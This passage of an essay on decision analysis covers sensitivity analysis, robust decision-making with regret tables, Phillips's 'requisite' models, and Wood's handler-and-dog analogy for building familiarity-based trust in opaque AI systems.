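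A small world can mislead even if every number in it is a correct average. The crew valued stopping the burn at 70. Suppose stopping means relying on backup equipment that shares parts with the engine, so that stopping is worth 80 if the engine is sound and 30 if it is faulty. With a 0.2 probability of a fault, the average is still 70, and the advice to continue is still right. But the fault probability above which they should stop rises from 0.3 to 0.4. A ground team that put the probability at 0.35 and used the simple model would stop, because it values stopping at 70 and continuing at 65. In the fuller model, stopping is worth only 62.5, so they should continue.

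Printed numbers can also look more exact than the judgements behind them. The crew might admit that their 0.2 could be anything from 0.05 to 0.4. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research institute RAND set out a method for such cases called robust decision-making. Analysts test each plan under many combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it. They often score a plan by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available plan under the same assumptions.

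The next table applies this to the engine burn. It includes the option of feeding the fuel to another engine, which is worth 88 whether or not the first engine is faulty.

| Probability of a fault | Continue | Stop | Use the other engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 70 | 88 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 70 | 88 |
| Largest regret | 28 | 25 | 7 |

Using the other engine is never more than 7 points worse than the best choice, so the crew can choose it without agreeing on the probability. But if nobody had thought of the other engine, the largest regret would be 10 for continuing and 25 for stopping, and a crew using this method would continue. Robust decision-making helps when the numbers are uncertain, and searching for failures may prompt people to think of new plans, but the method cannot be used to score a plan that nobody has proposed.

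In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips (2025), an academic and consultant for more than 50 years, says a model need only be "requisite", or good enough in form and content to resolve the problem. A group can tell its model is requisite when working on it no longer gives anyone new ideas. The group's members need not agree on every number.

Phillips's first published case was a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. For 11 months the board had rejected any change to the design. Phillips interviewed the managers and drew a decision tree. The tree reminded the managing director that an earlier product launch had gone badly, so they added the risk of another bad launch. The new design came out ahead in the tree. When board members disputed the probabilities and financial values, a portable computer recalculated the result in the meeting. The old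 design came out ahead only if three of the members' changes to these numbers were made together. No member believed all three, and the board approved the new design.

This was an effective use of sensitivity analysis, but the argument that ended the dispute has a gap. If three members each believed a different one of the changes, and each was right about their own subject, the old design would be better even though no single member thought so. The board also needed to ask how likely it was that all three changes were correct.

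The same article, *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, describes a company that had paid consultants to advise on whether to build a factory. The consultants interviewed the staff, built a model on their own, and made a recommendation that the company thought missed the real problem. Phillips then built a new model together with the staff, which led them to decide to refurbish an existing factory, and the company soon did so. A language model that delivers a finished influence diagram works much as those consultants did, and people may learn little from the diagram unless they help to build it.

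These are a practitioner's accounts of his own successes, with no comparison groups. They show that such models can help people agree and act, but not that the decisions were good. A group whose members share a blind spot will also run out of new ideas.

### Partners known by their behaviour

Perhaps a team can do without stated reasons if its members know each other well enough. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people should treat opaque AI systems in war and medicine much as handlers treat trained dogs. A handler cannot see why a dog acts as it does, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about animal behaviour. Wood holds that good teamwork depends mainly on familiarity, and that transparency is at most a help.

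Under the proposal, handlers would work with a system while it is being trained, learn what data it uses, and try to trick or break it. They would go with it into the field, help repair and retrain it, and bear responsibility for what it does, as a dog's handler does for the dog. An explanation could help someone who already knows the system well, but Wood warns that it could also give a false sense of security and dull the handler's instincts. Consistent with that warning, participants in the RoboLeader experiments showed complacency when given fuller displays.

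Wood also lists ways the comparison fails. One error can spread through a network to many machines at once. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or excitement, while AI systems fail because of programming errors, bad data or an enemy's interference. A single mistake by an AI system may therefore be a sign of a wider fault. Handlers can also become too attached to their machines. One soldier brought in a damaged bomb-disposal robot in tears and asked the repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

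Familiarity with a machine would help people recognise the cases it gets wrong, which explanations have mostly failed to do. But familiarity is a form of intuition, so it has to meet Klein and Kahneman's conditions. The system must behave regularly, and the handler must see its mistakes soon after it makes them. A software update can break the first condition overnight. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) found that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the team perform worse, because the new version makes mistakes in cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

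Rare failures are a problem for the second condition. If a system fails 1% of the time, a handler has about a 5% chance of seeing it succeed 300 times in a row. Wood recognises that those 300 successes are also weak evidence of how the system will perform in unfamiliar conditions.

A handler can combine familiarity with an explicit model by modelling the decision to release the system, without knowing how the system reasons. Suppose a mistaken release would be 50 times as bad as a missed opportunity. Releasing the system is then justified only if the probability of a mistake is below 1/51, or about 2%. After 300 successful runs in clear weather, the handler has good grounds for thinking the probability is that low. In fog, the handler has seen only 20 runs, all successful. A system that failed 2% of the time would succeed in all 20 runs about two times in three, so the handler's good feeling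 about the system does not yet justify releasing it in fog.
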